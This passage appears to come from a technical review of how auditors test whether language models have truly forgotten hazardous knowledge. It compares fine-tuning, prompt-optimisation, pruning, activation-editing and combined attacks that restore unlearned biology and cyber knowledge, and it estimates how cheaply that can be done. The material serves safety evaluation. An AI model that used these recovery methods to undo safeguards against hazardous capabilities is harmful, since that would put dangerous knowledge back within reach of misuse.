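Some auditors limit re-teaching by fine-tuning on very few examples, as Łucki and colleagues did with five. Feng and colleagues describe those five as coming from the retain set, not the forget set, which would make re-teaching even less likely. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) trains on 10% or 30% of the forget set and tests on the rest, where every unlearned model scored 0% before the attack. In the worst case, training on 10% raised accuracy on the held-out facts above 60%. A small attack that succeeds is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, but a model that withstands one may still fail against an attacker with more data.

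Fine-tuning on unrelated data cannot teach a model the hazardous subject, so any capability that returns was still in the model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most hazardous capabilities in a model unlearned with RMU. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* found that fine-tuning on the removed subject is generally the stronger attack, so passing a test with unrelated data is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who has papers on the subject.

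Text that is related to the removed material but doesn't contain it falls between these two. In an early demonstration in 2024, Shengyuan Hu and colleagues made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel. After they fine-tuned it on general descriptions of the characters, the model reproduced the passage. For a while, the accepted explanation was that recovery is stronger when the fine-tuning text is closer in topic to the removed material.

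*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in the evidence that fine-tuning on related text recovers more unlearned knowledge. Earlier comparisons trained for one full pass over each dataset, so larger datasets got more training steps. They also measured recovery only at the end, although it often peaked earlier. With equal numbers of steps and a measurement after each one, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as related text.

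Yoon and colleagues then used TOFU to separate the effects of topic and sentence form. The target questions asked for the full names of authors the model had unlearned. One attack trained the model on other questions about the same authors, and another trained it on name questions about different authors. The second attack consistently recovered more of the target names, even though only the first attack's data contained them. Against a model that had gone through 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first attack recovered nothing, while the second worked after a few updates.

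This is good evidence that the model recovered the knowledge rather than being taught it again, because the successful attack never showed it the answers. It also means an auditor who picks training data by topic alone could miss an effective attack. Yoon and colleagues found that paraphrasing the forget set into many forms before unlearning suppresses this kind of recovery, so a test should vary the form of the attacker's data too.

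The last alternative is to count how many steps a model needs to regain a fact. If it relearns the fact faster than a model learns a new one, some trace probably survived. Deeb and Roger object that a step count means little without a baseline, and that a defence can slow training without removing any knowledge. An unlearned model may also need fewer steps because it still answers slightly better than chance.

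*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) shows how to correct for such a head start, although it studies ordinary forgetting rather than deliberate unlearning. It compares a model that once learned the facts with one that has a control training history, and estimates the first model's relearning advantage on facts where it had no measured lead at the start. The advantage remained in all three repetitions of the experiment. Some of these estimates extrapolate beyond the data, and the paper doesn't claim to have removed every remaining difference, but the correction would suit an unlearning audit well.

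### How newer methods fare

Developers of new unlearning methods now often include a fine-tuning attack in their evaluations, but the attacks differ so much that the results are hard to compare. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) uses one of the lightest. It trains its model, TRU, on 15 examples once or on 5 examples three times, a total of 15 either way, counting repeats. TRU's score for unlearning quality on WMDP biology fell from 7.01 to 6.56 and 6.62. Deeb and Roger's attack uses 3,768 examples at each learning rate, also counting repeats. TRU is meant to recognise questions within the removed subject, so its score may have stayed stable because the model kept refusing to answer them, not because it had lost the knowledge. The paper also tests translations and jailbreak prompts but reports no stronger fine-tuning attack.

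In *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025) used their method, PRISM, to unlearn Harry Potter text, then fine-tuned the model on up to 400 samples from the forget set. The model's score for knowledge of the books was 0 after unlearning, 0.3 after 50 steps of the attack, 16.8 after 75 and 33.0 after 100, when NPO scored 34.1. Verbatim recall stayed lower than with NPO, at 6.8 compared with 20.6. PRISM therefore seems to protect the wording of a text much better than its content, and the content is what matters for hazardous knowledge. A developer who stopped the test at 50 steps would have concluded that PRISM protected the content well. Yan and colleagues took the attacker's data from the same forget set they used to measure recall, so some of the rise may be re-teaching. They varied the number of samples and steps but report no attack from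 outside their team.

The most promising results come from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few *dominant components* account for most of the variation, and many *minor components* account for a little each. Existing methods mostly change the dominant ones, and fine-tuning on related facts easily changes them back. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along a direction is about

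1 − exp(−*c*σ²*t*)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *t* is the number of training steps and *c* is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change along one direction, they reverse only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, which would need 1,000 steps to reach 90%.

Their method, *minor component unlearning* (MCU), leaves the average activation and the most dominant components out of the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes into the minor components. They combine it with two existing techniques. *MLP Breaking* makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer orthogonal to their original values, and *CIR* filters dominant directions out of the weight updates. The attack retrains the model on T, with 100 passes through the WMDP questions and 30 through *Years*. The scores below are the average probability the model gives the right answer on held-out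 questions.

| Score after the attack | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| RMU + MCU | 53.9% | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

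The last combination kept scores close to guessing and preserved almost all of the model's general ability. But most of the protection on WMDP comes from CIR. MCU alone barely improves RMU there, and SAM, an older technique that trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, gives the best result on cybersecurity.

The test sets are also very small. WMDP contributes only 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, and V contains a fifth of them, about 41 and 29. With 29 questions, the 95% margin of error can be as large as 18 points, and the biology difference between CIR with and without MCU is about one question. However, MCU reduced the rise in score after the attack in all nine comparisons, across three models and three datasets, which strengthens the case for it. But Xiao and colleagues chose how many components to remove partly from scores after the attack, which favours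 MCU.

Xiao and colleagues also tried an attack on the model's activations. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations on T. After this attack, the score was 28.7% on cybersecurity and 28.0% on biology. They call this a strictly stronger threat model, which is true of the attacker's access, but the attack recovered less than retraining on T did on cybersecurity and only slightly more on biology. It is useful as a diagnostic, although a real attacker who had the original model would use that model instead. Their description of retraining on T doesn't mention a search over learning rates, which is what defeated RepNoise. No other team seems to have published an attack on MCU, and Xiao and colleagues' own formula suggests that longer training is worth trying.

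*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) includes an attack that broke its own method. BLADE trains LoRA adapters to make the model uncertain about each token of the forget set, stops once the uncertainty is high enough, and repairs damage to retained knowledge before each forgetting step. On TOFU, it reached a combined score of 0.80 to 0.85 for forgetting and general ability. After one pass of fine-tuning on the entire forget set, that score fell by 69% on average, which would leave about 0.25. The score of PDU, the strongest rival method, fell by 61%.

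This attack is stronger than anything most developers report, but it can't distinguish recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge, because the attacker trains on the same facts the test then scores. A model retrained without those authors would also learn the facts about them from this data, and Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report no such control. They ran the attack with one random seed and only on TOFU, whose facts come from fine-tuning. The result shows that BLADE doesn't prevent a model from relearning the facts, but it doesn't show how much the model had kept. Measuring that would require running retraining on T against BLADE, preferably on knowledge from pretraining.

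BLADE's high score before the attack isn't good evidence of removal either. In the smallest TOFU test, a model retrained without the forgotten authors still gave the right answers an average probability of 0.166, because some are easy to guess. BLADE's model gave them 0.002. This gap raises BLADE's combined score, but as with Nullify, a probability below the retrained model's suggests suppression.

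### One test from split to verdict

Suppose a developer claims to have removed 785 independent facts from a model. The certificate states that after an attacker fine-tunes the model on some of these facts, it will score at most 5 percentage points higher on the rest than a baseline model never trained on the facts would score after the same attack. The numbers that follow are invented, but the sizes match WMDP-Deduped.

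The auditor divides the facts at random into five parts of 157. Three parts are the attacker's training data, and the fourth is for choosing the learning rate and when to stop. The auditor scores the model on the fifth part, V, only once. Deeb and Roger made these choices using V itself, which inflates the result because they kept the best of 36 scores (six learning rates after each of six passes). The auditor then repeats everything with a different part as V, which gives 314 scored questions in total.

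The auditor runs the same procedure on three models. After the attack, the unlearned model scores 52%, the original 64% and the never-trained baseline 33%. The baseline's score shows that the fine-tuning taught some useful shortcuts, so the auditor measures recovery from 33% rather than 25%.

The unlearned model scores 19 points above the baseline. Each score has a 95% margin of error of a little over 5 points, and the difference has a margin of about 7.6. The true difference is therefore probably between 11 and 27 points. Even the lower end is well above the 5 points allowed, so the model fails. The attack recovered 19 of the 31 points that separate the original model from the baseline, or 61%, with a margin of about 22 percentage points.

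Suppose the unlearned model had scored 34%. Its lead would be 1 point, with a margin of 7.4, so the true lead could be as high as 8. The auditor could neither fail the model nor confirm the developer's claim. Using each of the five parts as V in turn would raise the number of scored questions to 785 and reduce the margin to 4.7 points, but the true lead could still be as high as 5.7. If the lead stayed at 1 point, the auditor would need about 1,070 independent facts to confirm the claim. The confirmation would cover only the learning rates, training lengths and data formats that the auditor had tried.

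## Running every family against the same models

A fine-tuning audit covers only attackers who fine-tune. It doesn't show whether attackers limited to prompting could also recover the model's knowledge. To learn whether results from one attacker family would have indicated that another could recover the knowledge, researchers have to run several families on the same model. Comparing separate studies can't answer this, because the base model, the strength of the unlearning and the choice of questions all affect the score.

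### Five attacks on three models

Łucki and colleagues ran five kinds of attack on their RMU, NPO and refusal-trained versions of Zephyr-7B. For the refusal-trained model, a recovery means that the attack removed refusals, not that it restored lost knowledge.

The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, with the equivalent bits per question in brackets. The original model scores 64.4%, or 0.50 bits.

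| | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.9% (0.01) | 29.5% (0.01) | 27.9% (0.00) |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% (0.02) | 38.6% (0.06) | 48.2% (0.18) |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% (0.27) | 46.0% (0.15) | 49.0% (0.19) |
| Pruning | 54.0% (0.28) | 40.4% (0.08) | 50.4% (0.21) |
| Fine-tuning on five examples | 62.4% (0.45) | 47.4% (0.17) | 57.3% (0.34) |
| Removing activation directions | 64.7% (0.50) | 45.1% (0.14) | 50.7% (0.22) |

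The team optimised the prefix, which is at least 100 tokens long, on six questions and then placed it before all the other questions. Pruning sets between 0.9% and 2.4% of the weights to zero, depending on the model. To remove activation directions, the team estimated how unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer and subtracted that component while the model ran.

An auditor who used only the logit lens would have rated RMU the safest of the three models, although it is the least safe when each model is judged by the best attack on it. The logit lens has some use, since it recovered a good deal from the refusal-trained model, but that is the one model nobody claims has forgotten anything.

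The strongest attack also depends on the unlearning method. Removing directions works best on RMU, probably because RMU pushes all hazardous text towards the same vector, which leaves one consistent shift to subtract. Fine-tuning works best on the other two methods. A regulator who chose a single attack after studying RMU would have chosen removing directions, which ranks only third of five on NPO.

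Three of the four candidate families also exclude pruning and direction removal, which edit a model without training it. A prober only reads activations, a prompter changes the text, and a fine-tuner trains the model. Only the compute-bounded family includes such edits, and this kind of attack recovered the most from RMU.

NPO resisted the attacks best, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. Its scores after the attacks range from 38.6% to 47.4%. None is clearly above the 46% from always picking the longest option, so the attacks may have restored little biology knowledge. But the NPO model also lost six points on MMLU, the general exam benchmark, while RMU lost one, so some of its resistance may come from being a weaker model.

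### How much depends on the details

"Removing activation directions" covers several attacks with quite different results. The 64.7% on RMU came from comparing the unlearned model with the original, but a real attacker who had the original would use it instead. When Łucki and colleagues estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, the best score on RMU fell to 54.6%. On NPO, the same change raised the score from 45.1% to 49.4%, above the score from five-example fine-tuning. The ranking of attacks on a single model can therefore depend on which reference text the auditor picks.

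The format of the questions also affects an attack's score. One prefix scored 31.2% on plain questions and 51.4% when the questions carried the markers that a chat program puts around a user's message. An auditor who tested only plain questions would have recorded a failed attack.

Prompt attacks improved most when the researchers adapted them to the defence. Earlier studies had reported that GCG, the standard way to optimise a prompt, didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues changed the optimiser's target, and gave more weight to early tokens because RMU's disruption persists once hazardous text triggers it. Those changes produced the 53.9% in the table. Diamant and colleagues later tried several attacks on an RMU version of Zephyr, and the strongest reached only 36.4%. The two teams may not have tested identical weights, but the gap suggests that a set of general attacks can miss knowledge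 that one tailored attack recovers.

Łucki and colleagues also made small typographical changes to the questions. Changes at regular intervals barely helped the attack, but when the team used the model's activations to choose where to make them, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. Finding these prompts requires access to the weights, but anyone could use them afterward. A certificate for prompting should therefore state whether the attacker may study a copy of the model first.

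A high multiple-choice score doesn't mean the model has become useful again. The RMU model still wrote gibberish with some of the best prefixes. With others it held a conversation, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident.

### Recovery from data without the answers

The five examples in the fine-tuning test came from the forget set. Łucki and colleagues repeated the attack with ten examples from WMDP's biology retain set, which contains general biology papers and excludes the papers used to write the test questions. Accuracy rose to 61.6% for RMU, 52.7% for NPO and 57.0% for the refusal-trained model, and general-knowledge scores fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully.

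This is the best evidence in the study that the NPO model still held hazardous biology. Ten harmless papers can hardly teach a model about dangerous pathogens, and 52.7% is well above the 46% shortcut. The result also weakens the case for NPO as a deeper method, because an attacker who tried only five examples from the forget set would have stopped at 47.4%.

Łucki and colleagues call these ten examples unrelated, but they are harmless text about biology, the same field as the hazardous knowledge. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the same kinds of attack on a family of methods derived from RMU, comparing fine-tuning on forget-set text, harmless text from the same field, and Wikipedia articles. Harmless text from the same field restored the knowledge, as in the earlier study, but Wikipedia articles did not, even with up to 1,000 examples. An auditor who took "unrelated"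 to mean any ordinary text and fine-tuned only on Wikipedia would therefore have passed models whose hazardous knowledge could be restored with harmless biology text.

Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text can still be enough to break other defences. When O'Brien and colleagues did this to models protected by circuit breaking, the protection soon stopped working.

Dang and colleagues made a model unlearn biology and cybersecurity together. Fine-tuning it on five cybersecurity examples then raised its biology score from 26.8% to 58.1%, against 63.9% for the original model. This result is especially hard to explain as re-teaching. The unlearning seems to have suppressed both subjects through a shared change, so reversing it for cybersecurity also reversed it for biology. The same attack left the biology score below 35% for three related models.

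### When five examples find nothing

Those sister models are the clearest case of short fine-tuning missing a recovery. Dang and colleagues added a direction that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment, in place of RMU's random one, partly to see whether unlearning could change a model's behaviour in other ways. They then attacked each version using WMDP's biology forget set.

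| Direction added | Direct question | Optimised prefix | Five examples | Removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26.8% | 30.1% | 59.0% | 62.8% |
| Truthfulness | 29.7% | 33.1% | 25.3% | 62.8% |
| Positive sentiment | 26.5% | 26.3% | 29.1% | 63.8% |
| Refusal | 26.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% | 62.5% |

All four models still held nearly all the knowledge they were meant to have unlearned. The five-example attack revealed this clearly in only one of them, and the logit lens did not exceed 28% on any. The truthfulness model would have passed every test if the certificate had covered only probes, prompts and five-example fine-tuning.

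The fine-tuning attack may have failed to restore the truthfulness model's biology knowledge partly because it damaged the model, whose general knowledge score fell from 54.9% to 47.4%. Dang and colleagues used a single learning rate, and searching over learning rates, as Deeb and Roger recommend, might have avoided this. But damage can't explain the result for the sentiment model, whose general knowledge score rose slightly. Five examples were probably too few for that model, because larger samples from the forget set or the same field did restore the knowledge.

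The prefix attack has a different weakness. It uses gradients to choose which tokens to change, and Dang and colleagues argue that these become uninformative when an unlearning method disrupts the model's activations. A failed search for a prompt may therefore be due more to the optimiser's limits than to the model's robustness.

Other tampering can also do damage that looks like successful unlearning. When Łucki and colleagues removed directions from a model that had unlearned cybersecurity with NPO, its score on the subject fell from 32.7% to 23.4%, but its general knowledge score also collapsed to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Limiting the removal to one layer left general knowledge intact and raised the cybersecurity score to 35.0%. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports a similar effect from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer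 bits. Among its 150 unlearned models, 4-bit quantization lowered many scores on measures that compare the model's text with a reference. An auditor should always report general ability after an attack and disregard a low score from a broken model.

Fine-tuning can also miss differences between models that prompt attacks reveal. Rybak and colleagues retrained NPO and SimNPO models on a small amount of the forgotten WMDP material, and the two models' relearning curves were similar. Those curves alone would have given an auditor no reason to expect the large gap between the models under the automated prompt search.

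Probing has sometimes been uninformative simply because it couldn't separate good measures of unlearning from bad ones. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods and the measures that grade them, was going to stress-test the measures with probing but left it out of the comparison because every measure got a perfect score on TOFU.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

The largest study of this kind is Che, Casper and colleagues' *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to one 8-billion-weight Llama-3 model, saved eight snapshots during each run, and added one model released by another team, for a total of 65 models. Five of their eleven attacks change only the prompt. The other six tamper with the model by shifting its activations, pruning its weights or fine-tuning it.

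Each prompt attack had to use the same added text for every question. For each method, the table shows the snapshot that best combined forgetting with general ability. Fluency is a score from 0 to 1 for longer written answers.

| WMDP biology accuracy | Direct question | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
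| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

No prompt attack got any of the eight unlearned models above 39%, so an auditor who used only prompts would have passed them all. Tampering raised seven of them to 57% or more. The exception was the model unlearned with TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, but TAR left this model barely able to write.

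Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps. One run took a single step on 64 examples of harmless biology and still raised the scores of six of the eight methods by more than 25 points. They describe all their fine-tuning as using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes runs with 50 steps and 400 examples. The single-step result doesn't depend on this, but a regulator who copied the attack budget into a certificate would need to know which figures are right.

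The study has no never-trained baseline, so some of the rise in scores after fine-tuning on forget-set papers could come from re-teaching the material or from improving the model's skill at multiple choice. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues shows that the second effect is real. They trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately wrong biology to make them even less knowledgeable, but the models' scores on hazardous biology often went up. The false statements can't have taught the models correct answers, and the team suspects that the documents drew the models' attention to biology in a way that helped them exploit clues in the test.

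### Three components and what they leave out

Che and colleagues tested how far the 11 attacks exploit the same weakness, since an auditor could run just one if they all did. They took the rise in each model's score under each attack and applied principal component analysis, which summarizes many separate scores with a few combined ones, called components. Three components captured 89% of the variation among the models.

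That is encouraging for an auditor with limited time, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. All 65 models started from the same Llama model, and 64 of them are successive snapshots from eight methods. Results from such similar models would fit a few components fairly well even if the attacks worked in unrelated ways. Also, a regulator cares most about the rare model that resists ten attacks but not the eleventh, and such a model could fall in the remaining 11%.

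The correlations between individual attacks are more useful for choosing a test. The prompt attacks had correlations of 0.78 to 0.97 with one another, so running all five gave little more information than running one or two. The tampering attacks were less correlated, both with the prompt attacks and with one another. LoRA and full fine-tuning differed from each other more than prompt attacks differed from attacks on the activations. The attacks grouped as "short fine-tuning" are therefore much less alike than the name suggests, and an auditor who tests this family should run both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

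### Predicting an attack and bounding it

Providers of closed models worry most about prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet, since their customers can only send prompts. An auditor with access to the weights might use tampering attacks to estimate how well such prompt attacks will work. The estimate could be useful in two ways, and a tampering attack that suits one use may be bad for the other.

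Suppose a future prompt attack will raise the scores of three models by 5, 10 and 20 points. A tampering attack that raises them by 2, 4 and 8 points correlates perfectly with the prompt attack but understates every increase. A second tampering attack that raises them by 40, 30 and 35 points ranks the models badly, with a correlation of about −0.3, but never understates an increase. The first would help an auditor decide which model to worry about. A certificate states a maximum, so its author needs an attack more like the second.

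Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks (shifting the activations, pruning, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text) correlated with the success of prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology predicted how models ranked under prompt attacks less well, but it gave a good upper limit on the success of those attacks. The better of a LoRA attack and a full fine-tuning attack matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

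In a harder test, the UK AI Security Institute ran a private prompt attack that most of the research team never saw. The fine-tuning result matched or exceeded it on 60 of the 65 models. Treating fine-tuning as a ceiling would have underestimated this attack on the other five, or one model in thirteen. The models are too alike for that to be a reliable failure rate for new methods, but the five failures show that the ceiling is not guaranteed to hold.

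Using fine-tuning as a ceiling also makes the test strict. Circuit breaking held the best of the five prompt attacks to 28%, while tampering reached 66%. A company that keeps its weights private could fairly object to failing because of an attack its customers can't carry out. Combining the two kinds of evidence may serve such a company better. Che and colleagues predicted the result of the worst prompt attack from the results of four other attacks. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks and 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks.

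The ceiling applies only to the questions the auditor used. The models' scores on the institute's own test of hazardous biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP scores. After allowing for that correlation, Che and colleagues found that most tampering results on WMDP did little to predict performance on the institute's test. The exceptions were pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text.

### Attacks that work only together

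All these comparisons run one attack at a time. O'Brien and colleagues combined two attacks and tested them on models with data filtering, circuit breaking or both.

The two defences have opposite weaknesses. Filtered models resisted long fine-tuning on biology papers, and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't change their scores on hazardous biology. Both kinds of fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking. To test whether models could use supplied information, the team had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked each question with and without its abstract. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the abstract contained the answer, because the method disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, whatever its source.

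A model with both defences resisted the abstracts, did better than filtering alone against prompts containing 16 answered questions, and withstood fine-tuning at least as well. An auditor who tested prompting and fine-tuning separately would have been satisfied. But when the team fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, no defence held. Fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract then provided the fact that filtering had kept out of the weights.

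A certificate that listed prompting and fine-tuning separately would have missed this attack. Auditors can't test every combination, since 11 attacks already give 110 ordered pairs and each attack has its own settings. It is more practical to identify what each defence relies on and combine the attacks that remove it, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

Like any attack that supplies the model with a passage, this one disproves a claim that the model can't help with hazardous biology, but not a claim that its weights lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a search tool can find a passage, a person could usually find it without the model.

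### Which tests would have given a warning

The table below shows whether each of three families would have revealed the problem, using recoveries from these studies. "Yes" means a test in that family scored above 46% by more than the margin of error for WMDP's biology questions (about 2.7 points), and "unclear" means the score fell within that margin. The last row uses O'Brien and colleagues' own questions and their judgement of whether the defence held.

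| Documented recovery | Small probes | Prompting | Short fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU on Zephyr: 64.7% after removing directions (Łucki and colleagues) | No (31.8%) | Yes (53.9%) | Yes (62.4%) |
| NPO on Zephyr: 52.7% after ten harmless biology examples (Łucki and colleagues) | No (38.6%) | Unclear (46.0%) | Yes (52.7%) |
| Refusal training on Zephyr: 57.3% after five examples (Łucki and colleagues) | Unclear (48.2%) | Yes (49.0%) | Yes (57.3%) |
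| ELM on Llama: 71% after tampering (Che and colleagues) | Not tested | No (38%) | Yes (a rise of over 30 points) |
| Circuit breaking on Llama: 66% after tampering (Che and colleagues) | Not tested | No (28%) | Yes (a rise of over 30 points) |
| Truthfulness direction on Zephyr: 62.8% after removing directions (Dang and colleagues) | No (28.0%) | No (33.1%) | No (25.3%) |
| Filtering plus circuit breaking: fine-tuning, then a supplied abstract (O'Brien and colleagues) | Not tested | No | No |

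Short fine-tuning gave a warning in five of the seven cases, more than either of the other families. Probes never gave a clear one, but this may understate what they can find, because the only probe in these rows is the logit lens and a fitted probe might have found more. The seven cases are also not a random sample of unlearned models, because researchers chose well-known methods and successful attacks are easier to publish than failed ones.

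Fine-tuning missed two cases. More examples would have been enough for the truthfulness model, but a larger fine-tuning budget might not have helped with the model that had both defences, because the attack also needed a passage in the prompt. A compute-bounded family would include every attack in the table if its budget and data allowed them, but none of these teams searched such a family as a whole.

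Studies of refusals also suggest that relying on one attacker family is a mistake, although their results can't be added to the table. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that defences built to stop fine-tuning can fail against attackers who never fine-tune. *TamperBench* (2026) runs eight tampering attacks on each of six models, but it too deals with safety training, so a regulator can't use its results to judge whether a model has lost any knowledge.

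All the recoveries in the table come from laboratory experiments. The researchers attacked models with about seven or eight billion parameters and scored almost everything by multiple choice. They didn't look for cases of people extracting removed knowledge to cause harm, so their work can't show whether any exist. Real attackers may be more persistent than a research team with a deadline, but they also need written answers they can trust.

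## Bounding attackers by compute, money and skill

The widest of the four candidate families contains every method that stays within a total budget, including methods nobody has invented yet, so a new kind of attack doesn't make the definition obsolete. But whoever writes the certificate has to choose the size of the budget and its unit.

### From training steps to dollars

Most papers report the length of a fine-tuning attack in steps. The model processes one batch per step, so the number of tokens is the number of steps times the sequences per batch times the tokens per sequence. Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Dividing the FLOPs by the speed of the hardware gives GPU-hours, and multiplying by the hourly rental price gives dollars.

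In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) base the last two conversions on the H100, a common data-centre GPU with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. They assume that an attacker achieves 34% of that speed and pays $4 an hour for the GPU. An exaFLOP (10^18 operations) then takes about 50 minutes and costs about $3.30.

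The number of training steps alone is a poor measure of an attacker's compute because a step can be almost any size. O'Brien and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or at most about 33,000 tokens per step, while Maiwald and colleagues used about 262,000. The longest attack by Maiwald's team took half as many steps as O'Brien's but processed more than four times as many tokens. Larger models also need more computation per token. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, a model with 3 billion weights needed 4.1 times as much as one with 650 million.

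### What fifty dollars buys

O'Brien and colleagues used little compute to attack their filtered models. They fine-tuned models of 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens of biology text, which takes about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOPs. This is less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the models originally, on 550 billion tokens.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50. They started from the reported 17 hours on two GPUs, which covered four runs, and assumed $5 an hour for a slightly newer GPU. Converting the FLOPs directly gives about 10 GPU-hours, or $40 to $50, which supports their estimate.

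Accounts differ on what the $50 attack achieved. Maiwald and colleagues say it recovered the performance that filtering had removed, while O'Brien and colleagues describe the same models as resistant to fine-tuning up to that point. It is therefore safest to read the $50 as the price of the longest attack that O'Brien's team tried. Full recovery may cost more.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 305 million tokens a large amount either. An attacker who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the hardware, code and expertise to run thousands more. They expect data to be the harder part, and suggest that collecting a good set of hazardous documents could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. If the documents cost $20,000, computing would be 0.25% of the total, so a budget that counts only FLOPs would leave out nearly all of the attacker's costs.

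### Putting viral proteins back

Maiwald and colleagues measured the resources needed for recovery more directly, using protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a sequence. They trained five models with the ESM-2 architecture from scratch, ranging from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens.

They filtered the training data at four levels. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the sequences). The next two removed proteins from all viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms (0.26%) or from every virus (0.88%). The widest also removed non-viral proteins that resemble viral ones (4.8%). At 3 billion weights, they trained only an unfiltered model and models with the two widest filters.

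Filtering mainly harmed predictions for viral proteins, and the harm was greater in larger models. At 3 billion weights, removing every viral protein lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, while predictions for non-viral proteins barely changed. Retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the total loss in language modelling on viral families.

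The team then fine-tuned filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, until each matched an unfiltered model of the same size. The costs below are for the widest filter and are ranges because the team tested the models only at intervals. The language-modelling column covers viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses.

| Weights | Cost to recover language modelling | Cost to recover mutation effects |
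|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs ($1.00–1.50) | under 0.15 exaFLOPs (under $0.50) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs ($14–15) | 0.6–1.2 exaFLOPs ($2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 exaFLOPs ($16–23) |

The $79 figure probably overstates the cost of recovering the knowledge that matters most. In the model with 650 million weights, recovering language modelling performance cost about $4 to $6 for dangerous pathogens and under $2 for other viruses that infect humans. The team also tried only full fine-tuning with one group of settings, so a better attack might cost even less. But recovery here means matching an average. After the full attack, the model still scored below the unfiltered model on a few individual tests of mutation effects, by up to 0.136 in correlation.

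These prices leave out the cost of finding the data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to such data where that is still possible, since their models mostly failed to generalize from some viral families to another. But when they fine-tuned a filtered model of 3 billion weights only on measured mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, its average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model, although an unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning stayed well ahead.

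Earlier work on Evo 2 lacked a comparison with an unfiltered model. The 28.9-hour fine-tuning run described above would cost about $116 at $4 an hour. Maiwald and colleagues point out that James Black and colleagues had also improved some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded viral genomes. But nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filtering, so neither result shows how much a full recovery would cost.

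### Whether larger models cost more to restore

Recovery can take more compute in a larger model because each token needs more computation and because the model may also need more tokens. Maiwald and colleagues report both effects. Working back from their figures, language modelling recovered after 1,000 to 1,500 steps at 150 million weights, 3,500 to 4,000 at 650 million, and 3,000 to 5,000 at 3 billion. The 650-million-weight model clearly needed more tokens than the 150-million-weight model, but the further increase in compute at 3 billion could come entirely from the extra computation per token.

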